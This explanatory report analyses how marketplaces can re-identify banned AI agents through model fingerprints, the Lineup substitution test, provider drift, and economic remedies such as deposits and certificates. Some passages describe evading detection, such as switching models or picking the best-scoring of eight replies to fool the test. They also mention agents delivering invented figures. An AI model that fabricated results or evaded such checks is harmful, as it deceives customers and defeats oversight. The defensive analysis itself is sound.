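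The test flags 40 of the 100 returning sellers and 99 of the 9,900 honest newcomers, so only 29% of its 139 flags are right. A test that compares activations inside both models found 63% at the same false positive rate. It would flag 63 returning sellers and 99 honest newcomers, so 39% of its flags would be right. Even if a test found all 100 returning sellers at that false positive rate, only about half of its flags would be right, because honest newcomers far outnumber returning sellers.

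The example also favours the test by assuming that no honest newcomer runs a relative of the banned agents' model. If 20% of them do, the text-only test would flag 40% of those 1,980 sellers (792) and 1% of the other 7,920 (79). About 4% of the flags would then point to a returning seller, although most of the flagged sellers would be running the banned agents' model or a relative of it.

In the same calculation done with odds, the odds that a given newcomer is a returning seller start at 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A match is 40 times as likely for a returning seller (40%) as for an honest one (1%), so it raises the odds to 40 to 99, or 29%. If a complaint has already narrowed the search to ten newcomers, one of whom is the banned seller, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the same match raises them to 40 to 9, or 82%. Fingerprints are therefore much more useful for checking newcomers who are already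 under suspicion than for searching through all of them.

### Adding a second test

If the marketplace runs a second test on the 139 flagged newcomers, and that test has the same error rates as the first but independent errors, the second test matches 16 of the 40 returning sellers and about one of the 99 honest ones.

| Tests | Returning sellers flagged | Honest newcomers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
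|---|---|---|---|
| One test that finds 40% | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| One test that finds 63% | 63 | 99 | 39% |
| Two independent tests that each find 40% | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| The same two, but the second repeats 10% of the first test's false matches | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Two tests that read the same signal | 40 | 99 | 29% |

The last row shows the result when the second test measures the same trait as the first. For example, if an honest newcomer uses Gemini to correct their English, two style classifiers may both match the newcomer to a banned agent that ran on Gemini. Repeating one test has the same limit, because an error with a lasting cause recurs each time.

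A second test is more useful if its errors have a different source from the first test's. An investigator who started with wording could look at how the agent's harness handles timeouts, or ask the hosting company to trace the account. The errors can still overlap, and a marketplace can measure the overlap by running both tests on sellers it knows to be honest and counting how many fail both.

Requiring two matches also has a price. In the example, 84 of the 100 returning sellers pass unnoticed.

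### Checking against a long list of banned names

If the marketplace compares each newcomer with 1,000 banned agents instead of one, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, an honest newcomer gets ten false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an honest newcomer matches at least one banned agent is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996%.

To keep the overall risk at 1% per newcomer, the marketplace would have to lower the risk per comparison to one in 100,000. It would then need about 300,000 error-free comparisons to show that its test meets that limit.

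The marketplace can reduce the risk of a false match by grouping the banned agents by model. If the 1,000 agents ran only 20 models, it needs 20 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match falls to 18%. But a match then points to a group of about 50 banned names, and the marketplace needs other evidence to choose between them.

Extra comparisons are easy to overlook. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, use the example of examiners who match a cut wire to a tool. The examiners reach one conclusion from many comparisons of the two surfaces, each of which could match by chance. Similarly, an investigator who tries four classifiers on ten deliveries and reports the best match has made 40 comparisons.

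Combining many weak clues can also produce false matches. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that records 1,000 traits of each person, each with a 0.5% chance of coincidentally matching a suspicious profile. The chance of matching 15 particular traits is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 people in a city of a million, all of them innocent. A marketplace that collects hundreds of small habits should therefore decide beforehand which ones count.

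### When the conversation changes the fingerprint

These calculations assume that a test's error rates stay the same outside the laboratory. *Contagious Fingerprints* (November 2026) found that error rates can change within a single conversation, because a model that continues another model's conversation takes on the other model's style.

The study concerns resellers of model access. A dishonest one sends the first four turns of a conversation to the model the customer pays for and the rest to a cheaper model. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message, so the later turns cost the most. In eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

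A text classifier was tested on detecting replies that did not come from Claude Sonnet 5.5, with its threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of genuine replies. It detected 97% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's replies when DeepSeek had written its whole side of the conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek continued a conversation that Sonnet had begun. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same developer, detection fell from 87% to 54%. Training the classifier on such handovers raised detection to 83% for DeepSeek and 62% for Haiku, but did not improve it for a substitute missing from the training data. The drop also depends on the models, and was only from 98% to 92% when DeepSeek replaced GPT-6.1 Sol.

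Further experiments traced the change to style. The change shrank when another model paraphrased the earlier turns. When a third model rewrote those turns in its own style, the substitute's replies became more like that model's. Copying explains little of the change, since only about 1% of the phrases in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the earlier turns.

This could create false links on a marketplace. A customer whose agent has been banned might paste the old conversation into a chat with an unrelated new agent and ask it to continue. The new agent's replies would then drift towards the banned agent's style.

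Probes avoid this problem. Asking for random digits or coin tosses exposed substitutes just as reliably after a handover. But genuine models' answers also changed in long conversations. Asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh chats and 7 in 77% of long conversations. With a threshold set on fresh chats, the probes wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28%. They wrongly flagged five of the nine models tested more than 15% of the time. A marketplace searching for a banned agent would face the reverse error, failing to recognise a returning agent because its reference came from a fresh chat.

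### Ranking the reply with Lineup

The remedy in *Contagious Fingerprints*, called Lineup, gives the reference the same history as the reply. The investigator sends the whole conversation and the customer's next message to the known model's official service, usually four times. A classifier then scores all five replies for how much they resemble the known model's writing. In this invented example, the agent's reply comes last:

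| Reply | Likeness to the known model |
|---|---|
| Reference 2 | 4.1 |
| Reference 4 | 3.6 |
| Reference 1 | 3.0 |
| Reference 3 | 2.2 |
| Agent | 1.4 |

If the agent runs the known model with the same settings, all five replies come from the same process, and the agent's reply has a one in five chance of scoring lowest. A borrowed style might lower the scores, but it affects all five replies alike, so the odds don't change. A bad classifier misses more substitutes, but it doesn't raise the rate of false alarms either.

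Coming last once is weak evidence, but a genuine model would come last four times in a row only once in 625 cases (1/5⁴). To combine less extreme results, Lineup turns each place into a number u between 0 and 1. Last place covers the range from 0 to 0.2, the next place from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on, and u is a random point within the range. Lineup then adds up −2 ln u over the turns. With four turns and a genuine model, the sum exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. The table uses the middle of each range instead of a random point.

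| Agent's places over four turns | Values of u | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, last, last, last | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 18.4 | Different model |
| Last, last, last, fourth | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 16.2 | Different model |
| Last, third, first, fourth | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 | 8.6 | Consistent with the known model |

In a test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each with three cheaper substitutes, Lineup wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine sessions and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns. Detection ranged from 57% to 97% across the model pairs. The 16 reference calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A variant that compares the replies as lists of numbers, without ranking them, caught every substitution.

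When an investigator uses Lineup to look for a banned agent, the test starts from the assumption that a newcomer runs the banned agent's model, so a rejection clears the newcomer of running it. On these figures, the test would wrongly clear about 6% of newcomers that do run that model and leave 19% of those on other models under suspicion. A newcomer is therefore only about five times as likely to pass if it runs the banned agent's model than if it runs a different one (94% against 19%), so Lineup is more useful for ruling suspects out than for accusing them.

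The scoring method needs the full history, which a reseller's customer has. A marketplace can see the messages but not the agent's system prompt or the documents it retrieved. In trials on open models, small changes such as an added system prompt caused false rejections in at most 14% of sessions, but a real agent's hidden instructions may be much longer. An operator who knows the scoring method can also generate eight replies and send the one that scores best, which lowered detection from 90% to 78%, so the investigator should keep the method private.

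### References that go out of date

In an earlier run of Lineup, the investigator collected the references two to four days after the replies. The test rejected three of 24 genuine sessions, when about one would be expected. The cause is uncertain because the run also used a different reasoning setting, but a change on the provider's side is plausible.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a provider can change what users get under a model name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider alters how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider serves a different model under the same name. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A marketplace that updated its Gemini 3.7 Flash reference after that date would have stored the newer model's answers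 under the older name.

Facchini asked models to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, GPT-4.1 showed a significantly different pattern of bias under the same dated identifier. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and nothing in a model's reply reveals a change. Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes rather than at fixed intervals.

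To do this, a marketplace has to detect changes that nobody announces. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. It accumulates evidence over successive rounds and starts a new baseline once it detects a change. In trials it detected a new model, a new version or quantized weights in the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. One real alarm occurred because a provider had moved the model to other hardware after a machine failed, so a changed fingerprint doesn't always mean a changed model.

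The provider matters as well as the date. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared one-word answers from the same model at different providers. In ten of 34 comparisons, the two sets of answers were further apart than those from the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A reference should therefore record who served the model and when.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping a public and a private set of probes. Anyone can use the public set to check a result. The private set varies over time, so it can still detect a change by a provider who has adapted to the public probes.

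Once the marketplace bans an agent, it can refresh the reference for the agent's model but can no longer question the agent itself. It should therefore save the agent's conversations at the time of the ban, along with answers that the official model gave on the same day. If the provider later updates the model, a returning agent may not match its own old record. The verdict should then be "unknown", since the update alone may explain the mismatch.

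### Watching, deposits and exclusion

The response should depend on how likely the flag is to be right and how much it would hurt an honest seller.

| Evidence | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| No match, or unknown | The same treatment as any other newcomer |
| A match on a public model | Closer watching, such as test purchases and saved conversations |
| Matches on two tests whose errors are largely independent | A refundable deposit or a limit on the size of orders |
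| Evidence that reaches the operator, such as a private model or the same hosting account | Exclusion, after a person has reviewed the case and the seller has had a chance to reply |

Failing to match a known agent is not a reason to trust a newcomer, because its operator may have changed models. A verdict of "unknown" should not count against a seller either, because that would penalise whoever adopts a new model first.

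Closer monitoring is a reasonable response to a single match because, in the example, most flagged sellers are honest and monitoring does them little harm. It also provides the conversations needed for a second test.

A deposit suits evidence that is stronger but still uncertain. Gatta and colleagues find that a deposit sellers can lose for cheating discourages cheating, but also raises the cost of honest work and can affect how much effort honest sellers put in. Xiong and colleagues suggest that registries could take such a deposit from a seller who loses a dispute. An honest seller who is wrongly flagged would temporarily lose the use of the money, while a returning cheat would have to behave honestly or forfeit it.

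Exclusion is hard to undo, so the 94% probability of a match from two independent tests is not enough to justify it. Of the 17 sellers flagged in that example, one would be honest. Evidence that points to the operator is stronger, but even a private model or a hosting account can have several users, and the seller may be able to show that it does.

A flagged seller can reply only if the marketplace discloses what it measured. Bruckner reports unusual endpoints as statistical deviations rather than fraud, lists innocent explanations such as updated weights, and publishes the raw answers so that the companies named can contest the findings. A marketplace could give the seller the date, the threshold, the scores and the saved answers, and withhold only the private probes it still uses.

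## Whether re-identification makes a new name unprofitable

Recognising some returning cheats deters cheating only if it makes cheating and returning under a new name less profitable than staying honest. Friedman and Resnick modelled that choice, and their model can be used to work out how good recognition would have to be.

### Why newcomers pay for whitewashing

In the model, many players meet in random pairs each round, and each player chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. The table shows what the first player gets.

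| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

A player always earns 1 more by cheating than by cooperating (2 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the partner cheats). After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up the full record of every name.

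If nobody can change names, a simple rule can keep players honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and cooperate with everyone else. A player who cheats gains 1 now and, if still playing in the next round, loses 2 when the new partner retaliates. The probability of still playing is 1 − α, so cheating is unprofitable if 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, that is, if α ≤ 1/2.

If players can change names freely, the rule breaks down, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and find a partner who cooperates. Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that veterans cheat them part of the time and they put up with it. Someone who cheats and changes names has to go through this again. On eBay, for example, new sellers might have to accept lower prices, and new buyers might have to wait for their cheques to clear.

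If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, and most of those newcomers have done nothing wrong. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 0.95, so each player loses about half a point over an average stay of ten rounds.

One rule that spares newcomers is for everyone to cheat forever after the first offence. This would deter deliberate cheating, but a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove, assuming α is below 0.3, that no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues if players sometimes make mistakes and there are enough players for mistakes to happen in nearly every round. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to make a fresh start unattractive. Having veterans cheat newcomers creates that difference with the smallest total loss, because the veteran's gain of 1 partly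 offsets the newcomer's loss of 2.

### Adding a chance of recognition

Players in this model cannot recognise a returning cheat. The following extension, which is original to this report, lets them do so.

Suppose a marketplace recognises a returning cheat with probability d, and the cheat's next partner then retaliates as if the name had never changed. If players leave at rate α, the cheat expects to lose 2d(1 − α). The gain from cheating is 1, so cheating is unprofitable if 2d(1 − α) ≥ 1. With α = 0.1, a marketplace that recognised at least 56% of returning cheats could treat all other newcomers as well as it treats veterans. If players leave faster, it has to recognise more returning cheats (71% at α = 0.3).

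When d is lower, dues have to make up the difference. Let D be the amount that an unrecognised newcomer expects to lose in the first round compared with a veteran. A returning cheat loses 2 with probability d and D otherwise, so the condition becomes:

(1 − α)(2d + (1 − d)D) ≥ 1, or D ≥ (1/(1 − α) − 2d) ÷ (1 − d)

The marketplace also mistakes some honest newcomers for banned sellers. If this happens to 5% of honest newcomers, those newcomers each lose 2, and the other 95% pay the dues. At d = 0.5, an honest newcomer expects to lose 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.22 = 0.31. The table uses α = 0.1.

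| Returning cheats recognised | Dues needed | Expected loss of an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no test) | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 56% | 0 | 0.10 |

Even a mediocre test would therefore help honest newcomers if it deters cheats as the model predicts. With the error rates of Han and colleagues' text-only lineage test (40% found, 1% wrongly matched), an honest newcomer's expected loss would fall to 0.53.

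If the test deters nearly everyone who would otherwise cheat, almost all of its flags will be wrong, because hardly any cheats are left to flag. A marketplace that judged the test by its share of correct flags might then abandon it while it was working.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Cheating always gains 1, and retaliation always costs 2.
- Operators know d and compare average payoffs.
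- Every partner sees a match and acts on it.
- An honest newcomer faces the test once, on joining.
- The operator does nothing to avoid recognition.

The first assumption matters because real frauds differ in size. If cheating gained 5 instead of 1, a single round of retaliation would not deter it even with perfect recognition, since the cheat would expect to lose only 1.8. The marketplace could punish a recognised name for as long as the operator uses it, but the operator would soon drop that name too and try again. If each new name has an independent chance d of being recognised, the total expected loss is 2x ÷ (1 − x), where x = d(1 − α). Without any dues, d would have to be at least 0.37 to deter a gain of 1, 0.79 for a gain of 5, and 0.93 for a gain of 10.

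### Switching to another model

The last assumption is the weakest. An operator who expects a fingerprint test can change the model as well as the name, and the test will then match the newcomer to the banned agent only by mistake. With the 5% error rate and dues of 0.22, an operator who switches models expects to lose 0.28 in the next round. Cheating then remains unprofitable only if switching costs at least 0.72, nearly three quarters of the gain from cheating.

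Switching from one rented model to another can be as simple as changing the model name in the settings, adjusting the prompt and checking the results. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that new models gain most of their users within weeks. So many operators already have a second model connected. But models are not fully interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026), also using OpenRouter data, found that demand responds little to price, and that many users will pay more for quality or reliability. An operator who gives up the best model for a task may therefore lose some customers.

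Suppose the agent that sells summaries of company accounts takes $2,000 for a batch and delivers invented figures. Switching models would have to cost the operator about $1,440 to make the fraud unprofitable. If adapting the agent to another rented model takes a day's work worth $300, the fraud still pays. If the agent depends on a private model that would cost $5,000 to replace, switching doesn't pay, and the operator has to keep the old model and risk recognition. (These amounts are invented.)

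An operator who plans a fraud from the start will therefore choose a rented model. Recognition of private models mainly deters operators who have already invested in one, and they had more to lose anyway. A marketplace could still charge lower dues to sellers who register a fingerprint of their private model, since abandoning it would be expensive. The marketplace would have to check that the model was expensive to make, because one fine-tuned in an afternoon is easy to replace.

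Many agents also earn too little to justify the tests. Xiong and colleagues linked payments on the Base blockchain to some individual agents, which had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74 in total. A four-turn Lineup test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $0.45 in reference calls, which is most of what the median agent had received.

### Cashing in a reputation

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a long-standing player gains no more by cheating than a new one. Gatta and colleagues treat a seller's reputation as capital, measured by its average rating and the depth of the track record behind that rating. These two numbers determine how much business customers entrust to the seller. In each round, the seller can either work honestly and earn a fee on that business, or steal a share of it, pay a reset cost and start again with almost no reputation.

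A better reputation therefore discourages cheating by raising the future income that a cheat gives up, but encourages it by raising the amount that the cheat can steal. The following example uses the baseline values of Gatta and colleagues, in which an honest seller earns 6% of its volume and a cheat steals 70%. The largest possible volume is 1, the reset cost is 0.05 and a new name starts with a volume of 0.01. Income in the next round is worth 90% as much as income now, so a steady fee of 6% is worth 0.06 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.6 times the volume. The table covers the limiting case in which reputations change extremely slowly.

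| Seller's volume | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.585 |

The break-even volume is about 0.45, so the small seller stays honest and the two larger ones cheat. If future income counted for 95%, the fees would be worth 1.2 times the volume and none of the sellers would cheat.

In this example, the future fees a seller could earn under a new name add only about 0.005 to the value of cheating, so recognising the returning seller can remove at most that much. In Friedman and Resnick's model without dues, customers treat newcomers as well as veterans, so a new name is worth as much as an old one and a seller would lose much more by being recognised. Re-identification is therefore most useful on marketplaces where newcomers win business quickly. Where customers already avoid newcomers,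 most of the penalty for cheating is the loss of the old reputation, whether or not the marketplace tests for returning sellers.

Raising the reset cost from 0.05 to 0.11 works better here, because cheating would then be unprofitable at any volume. A deposit would also stop every seller in the example from cheating if it were 10% of the seller's volume, were forfeited for cheating, and cost the seller 3% of its value per round to tie up.

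Deposits also have drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues show that honest sellers choose lower quality as the required deposit rises, because the deposit grows with their business and makes extra customers less profitable. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can make sellers with a lot of business more tempted to cheat, though in the limiting case it never turns an honest seller into a cheat. They recommend setting the deposit no higher than necessary, and suggest paying interest on it or using assets with few other uses.

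They also compare a cheat who has to start again under a new name with one who keeps the old name and part of its record. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again. A marketplace that only lowers a cheat's average rating may therefore encourage more fraud than one that bans the name, even if the banned operator can return the next day under a new one.

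### Putting the record on the model

Another idea is to attach the record to the model, so that a bad review would follow the model from agent to agent and a new name would change nothing. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, suggests that fingerprints can help stop a bad agent from reappearing under slightly different names. But it argues that a reputation system has to distinguish the model family, the deployed version, the software around the model and the operator. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise treats two deployments of the same weights as identical only at the level of the model.

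A shared record would punish many innocent operators. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured how requests were distributed among frequently used open-weight models. The leading family received 32% of them, and the top five received 87%. Two requests picked at random would go to the same family about a fifth of the time. If a marketplace distrusted every agent that ran a cheat's model, one fraud would on average make it distrust about a fifth of the other agents.

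Frequent frauds would make this worse. Suppose ten sellers cheat in the same round, each on a model chosen in proportion to its popularity. The leading family would escape punishment only 2% of the time (0.68¹⁰). Its users would almost always be under suspicion, and the penalty would amount to a tax on the most popular model. As with the rule under which everyone cheats for ever after one offence, a single bad or careless player would harm everyone else. Rivals could also sabotage a developer by running a fraudulent agent on its model or forging a match to that model.

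A model's record would give its developer a reason to prevent misuse. A company that hosts its own model can look for customers committing fraud and close their accounts. The developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded the file, so a shared record would favour hosted models over open ones. Developers could also whitewash a bad record by releasing a slightly altered version of the model under a new name. A lineage test could link the two versions, but the marketplace would then have to decide whether the developer had fixed the problem.

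Keeping a record for a model is most justified when the model itself caused the harm. If agents run by many unrelated operators use the same model and all invent figures when they summarise accounts, customers should know that the model tends to do this, and its developer can correct it. If one operator tells an agent to invent figures, that should go on the operator's record. *ARMS* also recommends keeping the reputations of agents and operators separate.

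### Certificates that limit each person to one name

The obvious way to reach the operator is to require real names, but Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that keeps the holder anonymous. An intermediary gives each person at most one pseudonym for a particular set of activities, which they call an arena, without learning which pseudonym it is. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

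1. A person writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that the person has not already had a certificate for this arena.
3. The intermediary signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
4. The person opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to others in the arena.

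Encryption can do the same with digital messages. Others in the arena can distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest people have a reason to get one, and full cooperation returns in the model without dues. The intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym if it appears just after someone asked for a certificate, so holders should wait before using the pseudonym. A cheat could also persuade others to request certificates on the cheat's behalf.

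Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, develop a similar idea for an internet full of AI systems. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential, perhaps after checking a document or meeting them in person. The holder uses it to create a different pseudonym for each online service. A service can stop a banned person from signing up again, but neither the issuer nor other services can connect the pseudonyms, even if they work together.

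An agent marketplace could require every seller to hold such a credential and register all its agents under it. Changing the model, prompt or harness would not help a banned operator, so the credential would address the main weakness of fingerprints. However, many operators are companies, which could register agents under one employee's credential after another. The marketplace would also shut out people who cannot get a credential unless it accepted other evidence.

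### Fees, deposits and limits on trust

Entry fees need no proof of identity. An operator who changes names pays again, and the fee replaces the dues. But the same fee is a heavier burden for some people than for others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, deterring a rich player from cheating takes a fee of about 111. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from a whole stay in the game, and so would never join.

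Gupta and Singh (2013), in *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, found a similar problem with low starting reputations in file-sharing networks. With free names and an average reputation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, newcomers could start with at most 0.036 for honest members ever to do better than whitewashers. Starting that low would also discourage honest newcomers.

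They therefore propose lowering the starting reputation only when whitewashing is common, which the network can estimate without identifying anyone. Suppose a network grows from 1,000 members to 1,020 while 80 people join and 30 leave in good standing. Of the 80 arrivals, 20 account for the growth and 30 replace those who left in good standing, so the other 30 may be returning cheats. An agent marketplace could set its starting reputation this way, though it would also count an honest seller who quit after some bad reviews as a suspect.

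Restrictions on newcomers can also serve as dues. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a system in which agents that have earned little trust can handle only small transactions and must have oversight. These restrictions limit what a returning cheat can steal. In Friedman and Resnick's model, they are less efficient than dues that go to veterans, because the newcomer loses business that nobody else gains.

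A deposit costs an honest seller less than a fee, since the seller gets it back. But someone has to decide whether the seller cheated. Friedman and Resnick note that this requires a central authority, which an entry fee does not. A deposit also protects customers only up to its value.

Public blockchain registries don't solve the problem by themselves. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) argues that they let people find and address an agent but don't show that it is trustworthy, and recommends requiring deposits at registration and proof of personhood from reviewers. A cheat may not need a new name, because the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied calculate plain averages and accept almost any number as a rating. An agent with nine ratings averaging 20 could raise its average to 90 with a single rating of 720.

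Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each person rather than each address. They suggest grouping addresses by where their first money came from, a method that flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as possible members of coordinated groups. The same method could link a new seller to a banned one even if the model has changed. It could also wrongly link unrelated people who received their first money from the same platform.

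*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money cheats can put at risk without needing to recognise them. Each agent sets a limit on how much trust it extends to other agents, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. If honest agents have extended only two limits of 10 to a group of cheats, the group can put at most 20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any one time, however many names it creates and however highly its members rate each other. The trust used for a payment becomes available again after good feedback but is permanently lost after bad feedback.

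A new seller must pay a fee to get its first connection, so an agent that returns under a new name starts with no trust and must pay again. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment on Ethereum cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which would be a lot for purchases of a few cents.

| Remedy | How a cheat can get round it | What it costs honest people |
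|---|---|---|
| Re-identification by fingerprint | Switch to another common model | Some newcomers face false accusations |
| One certificate per person | Use someone else's certificate | People without accepted documents may be shut out |
| Entry fee | Steal more than the fee | Poor and occasional sellers stay away |
| Deposit | Steal more than the deposit, or win the dispute | Sellers tie up money |
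| Limits on trust | Earn trust, then steal up to the limit | Newcomers without contacts have to buy their first connection |
| Tracing through the hosting company | Run the model on a private computer | The company searches its customers' logs |

The first five remedies don't necessarily get customers their money back, though a marketplace could pay them out of a cheat's deposit. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, notes that a damaged reputation does nothing for the person who was harmed. It calls for a reliable way to trace an agent's action to a definite legal person, which investigators may use only through due process. A fingerprint match gives only a probable identification, usually of a model rather than a legal person. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues comes closer because it leads to a customer account and does not require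 every agent to register in advance.

### What pseudonyms protect

If a marketplace could always recognise returning operators, honest people would also lose the use of pseudonyms that are hard to connect with anything else. Friedman and Resnick mention members of support groups for people with AIDS, who could suffer if acquaintances learned of their illness. Others want to keep two parts of their lives apart, such as someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

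Certificates can accommodate this, because their designers choose how wide an arena is. One pseudonym for all online auctions would make sellers more accountable than one for each kind of goods, but would also reveal more about them. Fingerprints are not confined to an arena, because anyone who can read the output of two agents can compare them, with or without the owner's consent. If the seller in the example ran both shops with the same private model, a customer of both might be able to link them. Marketplaces that pooled their reference files would, in effect, combine their arenas into one.

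Being able to change names freely also gives people a second chance after an honest mistake. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a player who makes a mistake under a fixed name suffers for one round and then returns to good standing. A fingerprint file could keep the record for ever unless the marketplace sets a date for deleting it. The marketplace could also compare new agents only with those it has banned for fraud, and keep the results private. An operator whose agent had failed because of a bug could then start again under a new name.
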